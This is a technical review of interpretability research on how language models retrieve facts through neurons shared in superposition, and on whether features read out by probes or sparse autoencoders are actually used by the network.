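A language model starts by mapping each token to a fixed vector, called its embedding. The embedding of "Michael" cannot hold every fact about Michael Jordan, Michael Phelps and every other well-known Michael, because a layer of a model such as GPT-2 seems to hold only about 30 to 100 features at a time. The model therefore has to retrieve the relevant facts when it processes the surname. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the answer depends on both names together, so retrieving it requires computing an AND of "Michael" and "Jordan". If the MLP layers retrieve these facts, and the model can recall more facts than it has MLP neurons, then it seems to compute more ANDs than it has neurons.

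Some of these premises have better support than others. Experiments show that MLP layers do the lookup, at least for athletes' sports in one model. The limit on a single embedding is extrapolated from the number of features that sparse autoencoders find active at once. Names generally require an AND, but a surname that only one famous athlete has can identify the sport by itself.

The number of facts is mostly an assumption, though an estimate from the number of weights makes it plausible. In Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, each MLP neuron has 2,560 input weights and 2,560 output weights. If each weight stores one bit and a fact takes 20 bits, enough to pick one answer out of a million, then one neuron's weights can store about 250 facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also cites measurements in which the number of facts that language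 models store grows with their size as fast as information theory allows.

Even an exact count of the facts a model recalls would not show that it computes in superposition, because a network can get many facts right while computing few functions, as the two-neuron network for names does. A model that recalled which of 20 sports each of a million athletes plays would need only 20 functions, one for each sport. To compute in superposition, a model must make more separate properties readable than it has neurons, for example one for each person. A model that has to tell millions of people, places and books apart plausibly does this, but that is a further premise that the usual argument leaves out.

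### An athlete's sport in five layers

The most detailed attempt to see how a language model performs such a lookup is *Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. The team prompted Pythia 2.8B with text such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", each time preceded by one completed example about golf. They began with several thousand athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and kept the 1,500 or so for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. This filter lets through some athletes whose sport the model guessed, but the 50% threshold limits their number.

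The team then worked backwards from the answer. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and a few of them had most of the direct effect on the predicted sport. These heads read mainly from the last token of the athlete's name, so the sport had to be represented there already. This let the team remove the rest of the model in stages.

| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
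|---|---|
| Everything | 100%, because of the filter |
| A weighted sum replaces everything from layer 16 on | 98% |
| The same weighted sum, applied after layer 6 | about 90% |
| Also no text before the name, and no attention from layer 2 on | 85% |
| Two-token names only, with the two name vectors simply added | 86% |

The last row describes a small network extracted from a real language model. Its input is the sum of one vector for the first name and another for the surname. MLP layers 2 to 6 process this sum, and each adds its output to the residual stream. A final weighted sum gives a score for each of three sports.

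The extracted network is useful because it isolates the step in which a real model combines two names, so the team could check whether that step works like any known method of sharing neurons. It is not an example of a network computing more functions than it has neurons, because its five layers contain about 50,000 neurons, far more than the 1,500 athletes and the three scores.

### Does each neuron compute its own AND?

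Google DeepMind's simplest hypothesis, single-step lookup, closely resembles the six-neuron athletes' network. Under this hypothesis, a neuron computes something like ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1), several athletes share each neuron, and the neuron's output adds all the facts about the athlete at once. (Pythia's neurons use the GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU, which can also compute an AND.) The hypothesis makes three predictions, all of which failed.

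If every neuron works directly from the two names, none of the five layers should depend on another's output. The team tested this by replacing what one MLP layer passes to a later one with its average over many athletes. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut the paths leading out of layer 2. This result alone is not decisive, because layer 2 might change every name in the same simple way, such as doubling the surname's vector, and later layers might merely be tuned to that change.

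Single-step lookup also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about one person. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, including his sport, his college, his shirt number and his role in the film *Space Jam*. They replaced one neuron's output at a time with its average and recorded how much this changed the probability of each correct answer. A neuron's effect on one fact was almost uncorrelated with its effect on another. The only exception was a moderate correlation between the effects on the year the NBA drafted him (1984) and the year of an Olympic Games he played in (1992), perhaps because both answers are years.

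The low correlations are evidence against this version of single-step lookup, but not against every version. "Jordan's sport" and "Jordan's team" could have separate codewords, in which case different neurons would matter for the two facts even if each neuron computed its AND in one step.

The third test measures where the AND comes from. For a first name A and a surname B, the team defined the non-linear excess of a neuron as

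E(A and B) − E(A without B) − E(B without A) + E(neither),

where E is the neuron's average value for names of that kind. A weighted sum of the two names has an excess of 0, an AND has 1 and an OR has −1. Suppose a neuron averages 0.9 for Michael Jordan, 0.3 for other Michaels, 0.2 for other Jordans and 0.1 for everyone else. Its excess is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5.

If a neuron computes the AND itself, its input should have no excess, and its own GELU should create all the excess in its output. Among the neurons that directly affected the predicted sport, the neuron's own GELU created a median of only about 23% of the excess. The rest was already in the input, so earlier layers had computed part of the AND. The team warned that the test involved many subjective choices. It also includes neurons that amplify an answer found by earlier layers, and these would have a low share under almost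 any hypothesis. Still, like the path test, the result suggests that the lookup takes more than one step.

### Hashing the name before looking it up

The alternative hypothesis, hash-then-lookup, explains why more than one step would help. As with the eight athletes, a neuron that reads a sum of two names cannot fire for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also firing for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. Early layers could avoid this by hashing each full name, which means turning it into a new vector nearly perpendicular to those of all other names, even names that share a token. A neuron in a later layer could then add up the hashed vectors of all basketball players and fire for exactly those people.

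Hashing needs no knowledge of athletes, and even a layer with random weights does it fairly well. Under the strict form of the hypothesis, all the facts are in the later lookup layers, so the early layers should contain no information about sports and should process famous and unknown names the same way.

Neither prediction held. The team trained a simple classifier to predict an athlete's sport from the residual stream after each layer, and tested it on athletes left out of its training data. Its accuracy improved fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5, instead of staying at chance through the early layers. The MLP layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones.

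The evidence gave more support to a weaker form of the hypothesis. If a layer treated first names and surnames additively, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same sum as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. On a scale where 0% means this equality holds and 100% means it breaks completely, most of the MLP layers scored 60% to 70%. The residual stream rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6. So the layers create vectors specific to the combination of names, while also adding information about the sport.

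The team tried to confirm the lookup stage by removing from each athlete's vector everything in the span of the other athletes' vectors. The activation of a neuron that responds to baseball players, computed on what remained, still identified them slightly better than chance. The team later realized that this didn't show that the neuron used information unique to each person, as it had seemed to. If every baseball player's vector is a common "baseball" direction plus a lot of noise, 1,500 noisy examples don't determine the common direction exactly, so some of it remains after the removal.

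### A neuron for baseball

The layer 5 neuron in that test was the clearest sign of order in the extracted network. It is more active for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Fixing its output at its average raised the full model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the model uses this neuron.

This neuron's input weights partly match the direction it writes, so it amplifies a "baseball" signal from earlier layers. But after the team removed that part of its input, the neuron still favored the baseball player 83% of the time, so it also seems to do some of the lookup.

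On Wikipedia, the neuron also fired on words unrelated to baseball, including "External" in "External Links" and "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A commenter suggested that it fired on "goal" because it also lowers the score for American football, which doesn't have soccer-style goals. If so, the neuron partly detects evidence against American football.

The team concluded that it had mostly failed in its ambitious goal of reverse-engineering the five layers. It rejected the hypotheses that the layers use single-step lookup or cleanly separate hashing from lookup. It thought the layers might mix the two stages more loosely, but that this would be extremely hard to disprove. It could not explain how the weights turn two names into a sport, and advised other researchers to treat these layers as a black box.

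### Neurons for "social security"

The work on athletes followed up an earlier finding about pairs of words. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied 21 compounds, such as "social security" and "prime factors", that mean something different from their separate words. They looked for neurons in Pythia models that fire on the compound but not when either word is paired with a different one.

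Many neurons seemed to be nearly perfect detectors, but on a wider range of text they also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Looking only at a neuron's strongest responses hides this. For one such neuron, 16 of the 20 strongest examples in a sample of 10 billion tokens were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Several of these neurons together were far more reliable than one alone. Three neurons from one layer all responded to "social security", but each also responded to a different set of other phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. The six-neuron athletes' network works the same way. Word pairs also suit such a code very well because only one pair can end at a given token, so two compounds never interfere by being active at the same position.

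This was the first example from a language model of neurons sharing a computation in a way that resembled the theory. It falls short of a demonstration for two reasons. First, Gurnee and colleagues selected the neurons because their sum worked. A wide enough layer of random neurons also makes many ANDs readable, so being able to read compounds from the selected neurons does not show that training arranged the code. Second, the study covered only 21 compounds, far fewer than the number of neurons in a layer.

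The weights provide some independent evidence for computation in superposition. An idealized layer that detects many word pairs with few neurons needs large input weights and strongly negative biases, so that a neuron fires only when several inputs are active together. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mostly in the first quarter of the layers, where one would expect a model to combine words into phrases. Such weights are consistent with superposition but don't show how many functions a layer computes.

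### Do models correct small errors?

Other researchers have looked for a side effect of shared neurons rather than the computation itself. Computing in superposition over many layers produces interference, which the network must remove before it builds up. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) reasoned that a model that removes interference should be insensitive to small disturbances to its activation vectors, and tested this prediction in GPT-2 small.

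They changed an activation vector in an early layer and measured how the output changed. The output hardly changed under small disturbances, then changed quickly as the disturbances grew, a pattern they called an activation plateau. They also reported that pushing an activation vector towards another real one affected the output sooner than pushing it in a random direction. Lee (2024) later found that the comparisons behind this result were flawed because some of the disturbances subtracted the original vector, which mixes the effect of a new direction with the effect of weakening the old signal.

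Later work supports the existence of the plateaus. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski et al., 2024) found similar regions in trained models but not in randomly initialized ones, with boundaries that sharpened during training. Moving from one prompt's vector to another's typically crossed a single boundary in the output, even though hundreds or thousands of neurons switched on or off along the way. The flatness is therefore a property of the whole network, not the result of individual neurons being off.

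It also depends on more than having the right features present. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial vectors, made by adding together feature directions from a sparse autoencoder, had no plateaus like those around real activations.

But a plateau is weak evidence for computation in superposition, because any network that sorts its inputs into a few categories will give the same answer for nearby inputs. A more specific prediction is that the network will remove noise while preserving real features, so it should respond more to a disturbance along one feature direction than to one along a mixture of several feature directions.

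Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in six language models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. They rotated an activation vector in layer 2 towards a chosen direction until the response near the end of the model passed a threshold. Then they repeated the measurement for mixtures of two directions. For features they used directions that separate pairs of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They summarized each pair of directions by an exponent p, fitted to the points at which the plateau ended:

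(x/x₀)ᵖ + (y/y₀)ᵖ = 1,

where x and y are the amounts of the two directions in the mixture, and x₀ and y₀ are the amounts needed when each direction acts alone. If p is 2, the boundary is an ellipse and neither direction has any special status. If p is larger, the boundary bulges outwards, so mixtures have to go further.

In the main experiments, on Gemma-2-9B, the average p was 2.42 for the feature directions, 2.28 for directions from a sparse autoencoder, and between 2.03 and 2.05 for three kinds of control direction. For the feature directions, p stayed above 2 in all six models, and it fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated them towards random directions.

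The effect is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, the typical p of 2.3 means that an even mixture must go about 5% further than either direction alone. If each direction had a fully independent threshold, the mixture would have to go 41% further. The true p may be higher, because the directions tested only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and moderately misaligning the directions lowered it to between 2.3 and 2.6.

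A network can have a p above 2 without superposition. One with a single neuron per feature and a threshold on each neuron would also respond more to pure features than to mixtures. The prediction about superposition concerns more directions than the layer has dimensions, whereas the experiment used 33 of the prompt-based directions. The paper also mentions that a search for directions with the highest p found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

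More recently, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, examined how blocks of layers stretch and compress the space around activation vectors. Real activation vectors lie in regions that the layers compress, with stretched zones between them. Artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance don't have these stretched zones between them, but the layers' effect on them gradually becomes more like the effect on real vectors as they pass through more layers. The compression that corrects errors comes mainly from the MLP layers, where correction would be needed if features shared neurons.

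However, the regions seem to correspond to large differences in behavior. Moving the vector at a single token from one region to another made one model refuse a harmless request. Finlayson and colleagues explain the regions as a way of keeping the output coherent, which a model might need whether or not its neurons share computations. Error correction therefore removes one possible objection to computation in superposition, but it would look much the same in a model that didn't compute in superposition.

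### Single neurons for famous names

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) present the strongest recent challenge to the view that lookup is distributed in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They searched seven language models for single neurons that give access to everything a model can recall about one person, place or work. For each of 200 popular entities, they picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to phrases such as "The role of Donald Trump" and "The origin of Donald Trump".

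In Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of these neurons were in the first six layers. Multiplying the output of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. Obama's neuron also responded to misspellings of his name, and the neuron for Paris responded to the city's name in several scripts.

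The researchers then tried to make the model recall facts by activating a single neuron. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the vector at X to the average for all entities, and activated one person's neuron. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name. A correct answer was among the model's top five predictions 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated another entity's neuron.

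Other model families gave much weaker results.

| Model | Neurons that passed suppression, out of 200 | Of these, entities that also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Even in Qwen, these results are compatible with superposition for most facts. Its first six layers have over 110,000 neurons, so giving 200 famous entities one each would use less than 0.2% of them. In the absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues, the most important features also mostly got their own neurons, while the rest shared. Many of the 200 names are also single words, such as "Japan" or "Paris", so recognizing them may not require an AND.

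The neurons may also respond to more than the entities they are labeled with. In the published list, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, which passed the suppression test for both. A neuron could pass the tests and still respond to many unrelated phrases, as the "social security" neurons do. The activation test was also lenient, because the researchers chose the strength separately for each entity and allowed up to 200 times the neuron's usual difference from its average.

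Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as access points to distributed circuits. After a neuron identifies Obama, later layers must still supply his spouse, party and birthplace. But the finding does rule out the claim that recall is always spread across so many neurons that no single one matters.

Studies of where models recall facts add little about how they do it. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri et al., 2025) locates recall mainly in the early and middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, but used only 60 prompts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) found that the last MLP layer of the model it examined mostly amplifies or corrects predictions and rarely retrieves facts. Both results are consistent with the lookup of athletes' sports in Pythia's early layers.

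### Memories built by formula

Other researchers design MLP layers that store facts and compare them with trained layers. The design by Garcia and colleagues shows how a layer can store many more facts than it has neurons, without assigning any fact to a particular group of neurons.

Each fact links a key vector, such as one for a country, to a value vector, such as one for its capital. Each neuron multiplies two random weighted sums of the input. For every fact, each neuron's output weights include the value vector multiplied by that neuron's output on the fact's key. The layer therefore returns a sum of all the stored values, each multiplied by approximately the square of the overlap between its key and the input. If the keys and the input have length 1, a fact whose key matches the input gets a weight of about 1, while a fact whose key overlaps the input by 0.1 gets about 0.01.

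The small contributions still add up. If there are F facts, m neurons and d dimensions, the correct answer's lead over every rival is at least about

1 − C√(F log F / (md)),

where C is a constant. Take a layer with 10,000 neurons and 2,500 dimensions, and let C be 1. It could store about 480,000 facts, or 48 per neuron, and still keep half of the maximum lead. Some lead is necessary because attention heads deliver slightly inaccurate keys. In their experiments, a layer that recalled every fact correctly from exact keys often failed inside a transformer until the lead was large enough.

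This design is another form of the squaring neurons that can compute ANDs as products. Every neuron takes part in every fact, which would explain why Google DeepMind found no small set of neurons for each athlete. But when each key already has its own direction, even a layer without a nonlinearity can link many keys to values. The nonlinearity is essential when the input is a sum, such as a first name plus a surname.

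*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a layer of squaring neurons for that case, which looks up a fact from the sum of two embeddings. On the paper's recall task, pretrained MLP layers behaved similarly to the constructed one. Any layer that solves the task should give similar answers, so this is weak evidence that the weights work the same way.

The designs also still differ from real models. The best version by Garcia and colleagues needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained on the same facts, so gradient descent must find a more compact encoding. Their analysis covers a single transformer layer, and they leave pretrained models to future work. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) got a transformer to take more than 99% of its answers from a fact-storing MLP, but the transformer had been modified,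 for example by removing the residual connections, which the MLP layers of real language models write to.

### Which design fits the evidence?

The recent work makes computation in superposition more plausible but doesn't settle how a language model does it. When Pythia looks up an athlete's sport, the computation is nonlinear and uses many neurons across several layers. No known construction accounts for all the measurements. Sparse codewords in a single layer fit the "social security" neurons but conflict with the sport lookup, where the layers depend on each other. A dense memory like the one Garcia and colleagues built fits the scattered effects of single neurons, but not the baseball neuron or the neurons for famous names in Qwen.

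A trained model could well combine these methods, using a few neurons for its most frequent subjects and shared codes for the rest. This explanation would fit most of the observations, but it could also fit almost any other result. To identify the mechanism in a real model, researchers would need to do what they did with the codewords in the 50-neuron toy network. They would need to describe the code, use it to predict which answer the model will give when particular neurons are changed, and confirm the prediction on facts they did not use to find the code.

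## Does a readable feature show that the network uses it?

A network can make a property readable without using it. Researchers often look for a feature by training a linear probe, a classifier that compares a weighted sum of a layer's activations with a threshold. The probe's weights are a read-off vector learned from labeled examples. If the probe works on new examples, the property is readable, but even a layer with random weights makes many properties readable.

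### Reading an AND from random weights

Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer of ReLU neurons solves universal AND without training. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the neurons have no bias.

We can read "x₁ and x₂" by adding up the outputs of the neurons whose weights on the two inputs have the same sign, subtracting the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs, and scaling the result. About half of the neurons fall into each group.

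1. If neither input is on, a neuron's output depends only on the other inputs. The two groups have about the same total, so the reading is close to 0.
2. If only x₁ is on, the output also depends on the weight to x₁. The weight to x₂ has no effect on the output, and its sign is a coin flip that puts the neuron in one group or the other. The totals cancel again.
3. If both are on, the two weights reinforce each other in the same-sign group and partly cancel in the other. The same-sign neurons therefore receive inputs further from zero, some strongly positive and some strongly negative. The ReLU removes only the negative ones, so this group has the larger total.

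For example, four ReLU neurons could have weights (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with a reading that adds the first two outputs and subtracts the last two. When both inputs are on, the neurons receive 2, −2, 0 and 0 and output 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the reading is 2 before scaling. When only x₁ is on, they output 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the reading is 1 + 0 − 1 − 0 = 0. Without the ReLU, the reading would be 0 in both cases.

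Other active inputs weaken the signal. If they add 3 to each of the four neurons' input, the outputs with x₁ and x₂ on are 5, 1, 3 and 3, and the reading is 0. Only neurons near their threshold contribute to the signal, and the rest add noise. The typical error grows roughly in proportion to the number of active inputs and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of neurons. With 10,000 neurons, it is about 0.07 when three inputs are on and 0.27 when ten are. In an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, which has 3,072 neurons, this read-off would have an error of about 1.5 with 30 active features, which is larger than the signal. A trained probe could have better weights, but the theorem guarantees little at that size.

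If the layer is wide enough, a probe can find a function that the network never learned and does not use. Most of the readable functions must go unused because, by Adler and Shavit's count, a later layer's weights can specify only a small fraction of the possible pairs.

### XORs that nobody expected

In early 2024, the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks found that the exclusive or (XOR) of arbitrary features is readable in language models, though he had set out to show the opposite. Hänni and colleagues suggested that their theorem might explain this puzzling result.

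Marks used true and false statements about which country a city is in. Half of them contained the word "not", and each began with either "Alice:" or "Bob:". Linear probes on a middle layer of Llama 2 13B detected each of these properties. They also detected, almost perfectly, whether a statement did exactly one of two things, start with "Alice:" or contain "not", although the model has no obvious reason to compute this. If a layer only stored these two properties along separate directions, a linear probe could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%.

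The result was also hard to reconcile with how well probes generalize. Suppose a probe learns to detect true statements from examples that all start with "Alice". On those examples, "true" and "true XOR starts with Bob" always agree. If both had equally strong directions, the probe would learn an equal mixture of the two. On statements that start with "Bob", the two halves would cancel, and the probe would do no better than chance. In practice, the probe transferred well from Alice to Bob, though less well from plain statements to negated ones. The XOR directions must therefore be weaker than the basic ones, and the activations did vary much less along the XOR directions.

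To test whether the XORs were an accident of passing features through many nonlinear layers, Marks shuffled the model's weights. Probes could still read the names and the word "not", but not the XOR of the two, at least not above the 75% accuracy that is possible without an XOR direction. This is evidence against the simplest form of the random-network explanation, but it isn't decisive, because the probes had 2,400 training statements for 5,120 dimensions and could have missed a weak signal. In a small test on random networks, another researcher found that XORs became readable only when many copies of each input were present. A language model may also have many copies of some features.

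Marks leaned towards a different explanation, that the model computes many useful features that happen to correlate slightly with the combination, and a probe adds them up. Commenters proposed that the model computes many combinations early because it does not yet have the information to select the ones it will need, or that the XOR comes from shared components. If the same neurons or attention heads help compute both "Alice" and "not", the activations that "Alice" produces will differ slightly when "not" is present, and a probe can read the XOR from this systematic interference.

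The network that Newgas trained on universal AND shows how a useful computation can make an unused XOR readable. For a given pair of inputs, let P be the output of a neuron with positive weights to both inputs, N the output of a neuron with negative weights to both, and Q and R the outputs of the two kinds of neuron with one positive and one negative weight. If we ignore the other inputs, 4(P − Q − R + N) gives the AND. The same neurons also give the XOR exactly, as (20/3)(Q + R − 2N), although the training task did not require it.

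The XOR's largest weight is about 13, compared with 4 for the AND or for either input alone. Probe training often penalizes large weights, so when an input and an XOR fit the training data equally well, the penalty favors the input. This could partly explain why probes generalize better than the argument about Alice and Bob predicts.

Later evidence suggests that models do not make every combination readable. One researcher tried to reproduce the result with another model and product reviews, and reached at most 75% on the XOR. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) compared linear probes with probes that can also multiply two weighted sums. On a task about agreement between tokens, the multiplying probes ranked positive examples above negative ones more reliably, scoring 17 to 20 percentage points higher across several sizes of Pythia. They would have gained little if the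 models had already made the relevant combination linearly readable. A multiplying probe can compute an XOR by itself, so its success shows only that the two parts are present.

### Dictionaries that stay close to random

Researchers train a probe to detect a property they have chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of directions without labels, and researchers then try to work out what each direction represents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good scores on the usual evaluations show that such a dictionary has found the network's own features.

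The first test used artificial data built from known features. Each activation vector had 100 dimensions and contained about 20 active features out of 3,200. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (one type found three). The fourth type recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible. When some features were much more common than others, even the fourth type recovered only 43%. The other three recovered 7% to 9%, and nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

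The test on real activations compared dictionaries of 73,728 directions, trained on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, with three versions whose training was restricted. The first kept its directions fixed at random values and learned only when to activate each one. The second, called soft-frozen, let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. In the third, the weights that determine when each direction is active stayed random. The results below are for one type of autoencoder.

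| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one entry | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random activation weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on concept detection. For the causal editing score, the researchers changed one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checked that other facts stayed the same. They also had a language model describe what activates an entry and use that description to predict activations on new text. These predictions were 88% accurate for the soft-frozen dictionary and 90% for the trained one.

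The paper somewhat overstates its result when it describes the baselines as matching full training. In its repeated comparisons, the fully trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance every time, and they were significantly better at detection and editing in about two thirds of cases. The soft-frozen version is also less random than "near random" suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have an overlap of 0.6 with a real feature, while two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02. The version with fully random directions avoids this objection, but it does much worse on variance and editing. It detects concepts nearly as well, probably because the test picks the best of tens of thousands of entries for each concept, and some will correlate with that concept by chance.

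In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In the larger models, descriptions of the dictionary entries predicted their activations about as well as for trained models. In a trained model, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the random models they mostly kept responding to one token or a few. An entry for a single word can have an accurate description because the word is in the text, even if the model has learned nothing about it.

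Another check is to train the dictionary twice from different random starting points. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that with limited training, reconstruction can seem to have converged while the similarity between directions from different runs is still within 1.5% of the similarity between random directions. The two dictionaries can then describe the same activations about equally well with different lists of features, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the network uses either list.

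### Readable, produced, used

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a six-level scale, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of the scale, and claims near the top require an intervention. An account of computation in superposition also has to identify the operation that produced the feature, so it needs separate evidence for three claims: the feature is present, the network uses it, and that operation produced it.

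| Claim | Experiment | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The value can be read | Train a linear probe and test it on new examples | The same probe on a network with randomized weights |
| A particular operation produced it | Trace the weights into and out of the neurons | Whether the value was already readable before the layer |
| Later layers depend on it | Change the value and measure the output | An equally large change to something else |

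A value readable after one layer may have come from an earlier layer. In Google DeepMind's study, this was true of much of the response to athletes' full names. Weights can show where a combination first arises, but they can't by themselves show that training favored it, because random weights also produce ANDs.

A network can also use a feature that a linear probe reads poorly. For example, two rare features can share a single number, and a later ReLU can separate them. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use a feature.

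### Interventions can mislead too

Interventions test use most directly, but they can give the wrong answer when they push activations to values the network never produces. Suppose, for example, that a later layer uses only the AND from Newgas's four groups of neurons. With both inputs on, P, Q, R and N are 0.25, 0, 0 and 0, so the AND reads 1 and the XOR reads 0. To test whether the XOR matters, an experimenter moves the activations along the XOR's read-off vector until the XOR reads 1. The activations become 0.25, 0.025, 0.025 and −0.05, and the AND falls to 0.6.

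The push changed the AND as well as the XOR, because the two read-off vectors overlap. It also gave one group of neurons a negative output, which a ReLU can never produce. The change in the network's output therefore doesn't show that the network uses the XOR.

Comparing real inputs avoids both problems. Turning on x₁ alone changes the XOR from 0 to 1 and leaves the AND at 0. The later layer's output stays the same, as expected if the layer uses only the AND. For such comparisons, researchers need to know which other features could explain the result, and they rarely have a complete list for a language model.

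An intervention can also fail to show an effect when the network does use the feature. If later layers correct small errors, as the activation plateaus in GPT-2 suggest they may, they could remove a small change before it reaches the output. If many neurons share a function, disabling one may barely change the result. A stronger intervention avoids these problems but is more likely to take the network outside its normal range. When Yona and colleagues very strongly activated single neurons for famous names, a correct answer showed that the neuron could trigger recall, but not that it normally does.

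The editing scores of the soft-frozen dictionaries do not show that the network uses any single entry as a feature. The editing test learns which entries to change, so it can build a useful edit from many entries that mean little individually. A successful edit shows only that later layers depend on something in the combined change. The codeword swap in the network trained on fourth-power loss is better evidence, because it gave the neurons a pattern close to one that the network produces for another feature.

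## Which interpretability tools recover computation as well as stored features?

Most interpretability tools replace part of a network with a larger number of simpler pieces, trained to reproduce the original. Some tools reproduce a layer's activations, some reproduce what the layer does to its input, and some reproduce the weights. What a tool reproduces determines how much researchers can learn about the computation from the pieces.

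The 50-neuron network trained on fourth-power loss is a convenient test case because researchers already know roughly how it works. It computes the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, and each input has large weights to a codeword of five to seven neurons. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* proposes using the network to test interpretability methods but reports no such tests. The published tests used the older version, trained on squared error. The claims below about the fourth-power network are therefore predictions worked out from its weights.

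### Listing what a layer holds

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector x by a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary,

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where b is a fixed vector and each coefficient f is the ReLU of a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …).

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately while keeping most coefficients at zero, so it gives a short list of active directions for each input.

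For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's researchers trained dictionaries of up to 34 million directions, or features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance. One of these features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper acknowledges that researchers lack rigorous ways to check whether such features capture the model's computations.

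In the 50-neuron network, inputs range from −1 to 1. An autoencoder's coefficients cannot be negative, so a dictionary for the inputs would need separate directions for each feature's positive and negative values, 200 in total. A dictionary for the neurons would probably have only about 100, because a negative input leaves the neurons in its codeword off. Each direction would have large entries on the neurons of one codeword, so the dictionary would also show that codewords overlap.

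The two lists would still not show that the network computes in superposition. Another network could compute the 100 ReLUs on 100 separate neurons and then compress the results into 50 numbers, using the same codewords. It would only store the results in superposition, but its dictionaries would look nearly identical. The two networks differ in the computation between the lists, which neither dictionary describes.

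Researchers can investigate how a network computes with a feature by switching off the feature's direction at one layer and measuring what changes later in the network. In work that Shi and colleagues review, about 100 dictionary entries explained most of a small language model's behavior on subject–verb agreement, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But the account also included error terms, the parts of the activation vectors that the dictionaries failed to reconstruct, and removing them from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

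### Replacing the layer

The effect of one dictionary entry on another is hard to trace through an MLP layer because it depends on which other entries feed the same neurons. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the layer. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its hidden units, called latents, usually outnumber the original neurons, and only a few are active at a time.

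Each latent reads along one direction and writes along another. If latent i has activation zᵢ and writes along dᵢ, and a later latent j reads along uⱼ, then the direct contribution of i to the input of j is

zᵢ × (dᵢ · uⱼ).

For example, an activation of 2 and an overlap of 0.3 contribute 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The overlap is the same on every input, so researchers can calculate it from the weights. The formula does not cover effects that pass through attention, and it does not determine whether latent j will reach its threshold.

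Results conflict on whether transcoders are as accurate as sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues cite a study that found them at least as good at equal sparsity on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. Google DeepMind, in its release of tools for Gemma 2, found them worse at all six layers it compared. Differences in how carefully each team tuned its methods could explain the conflict.

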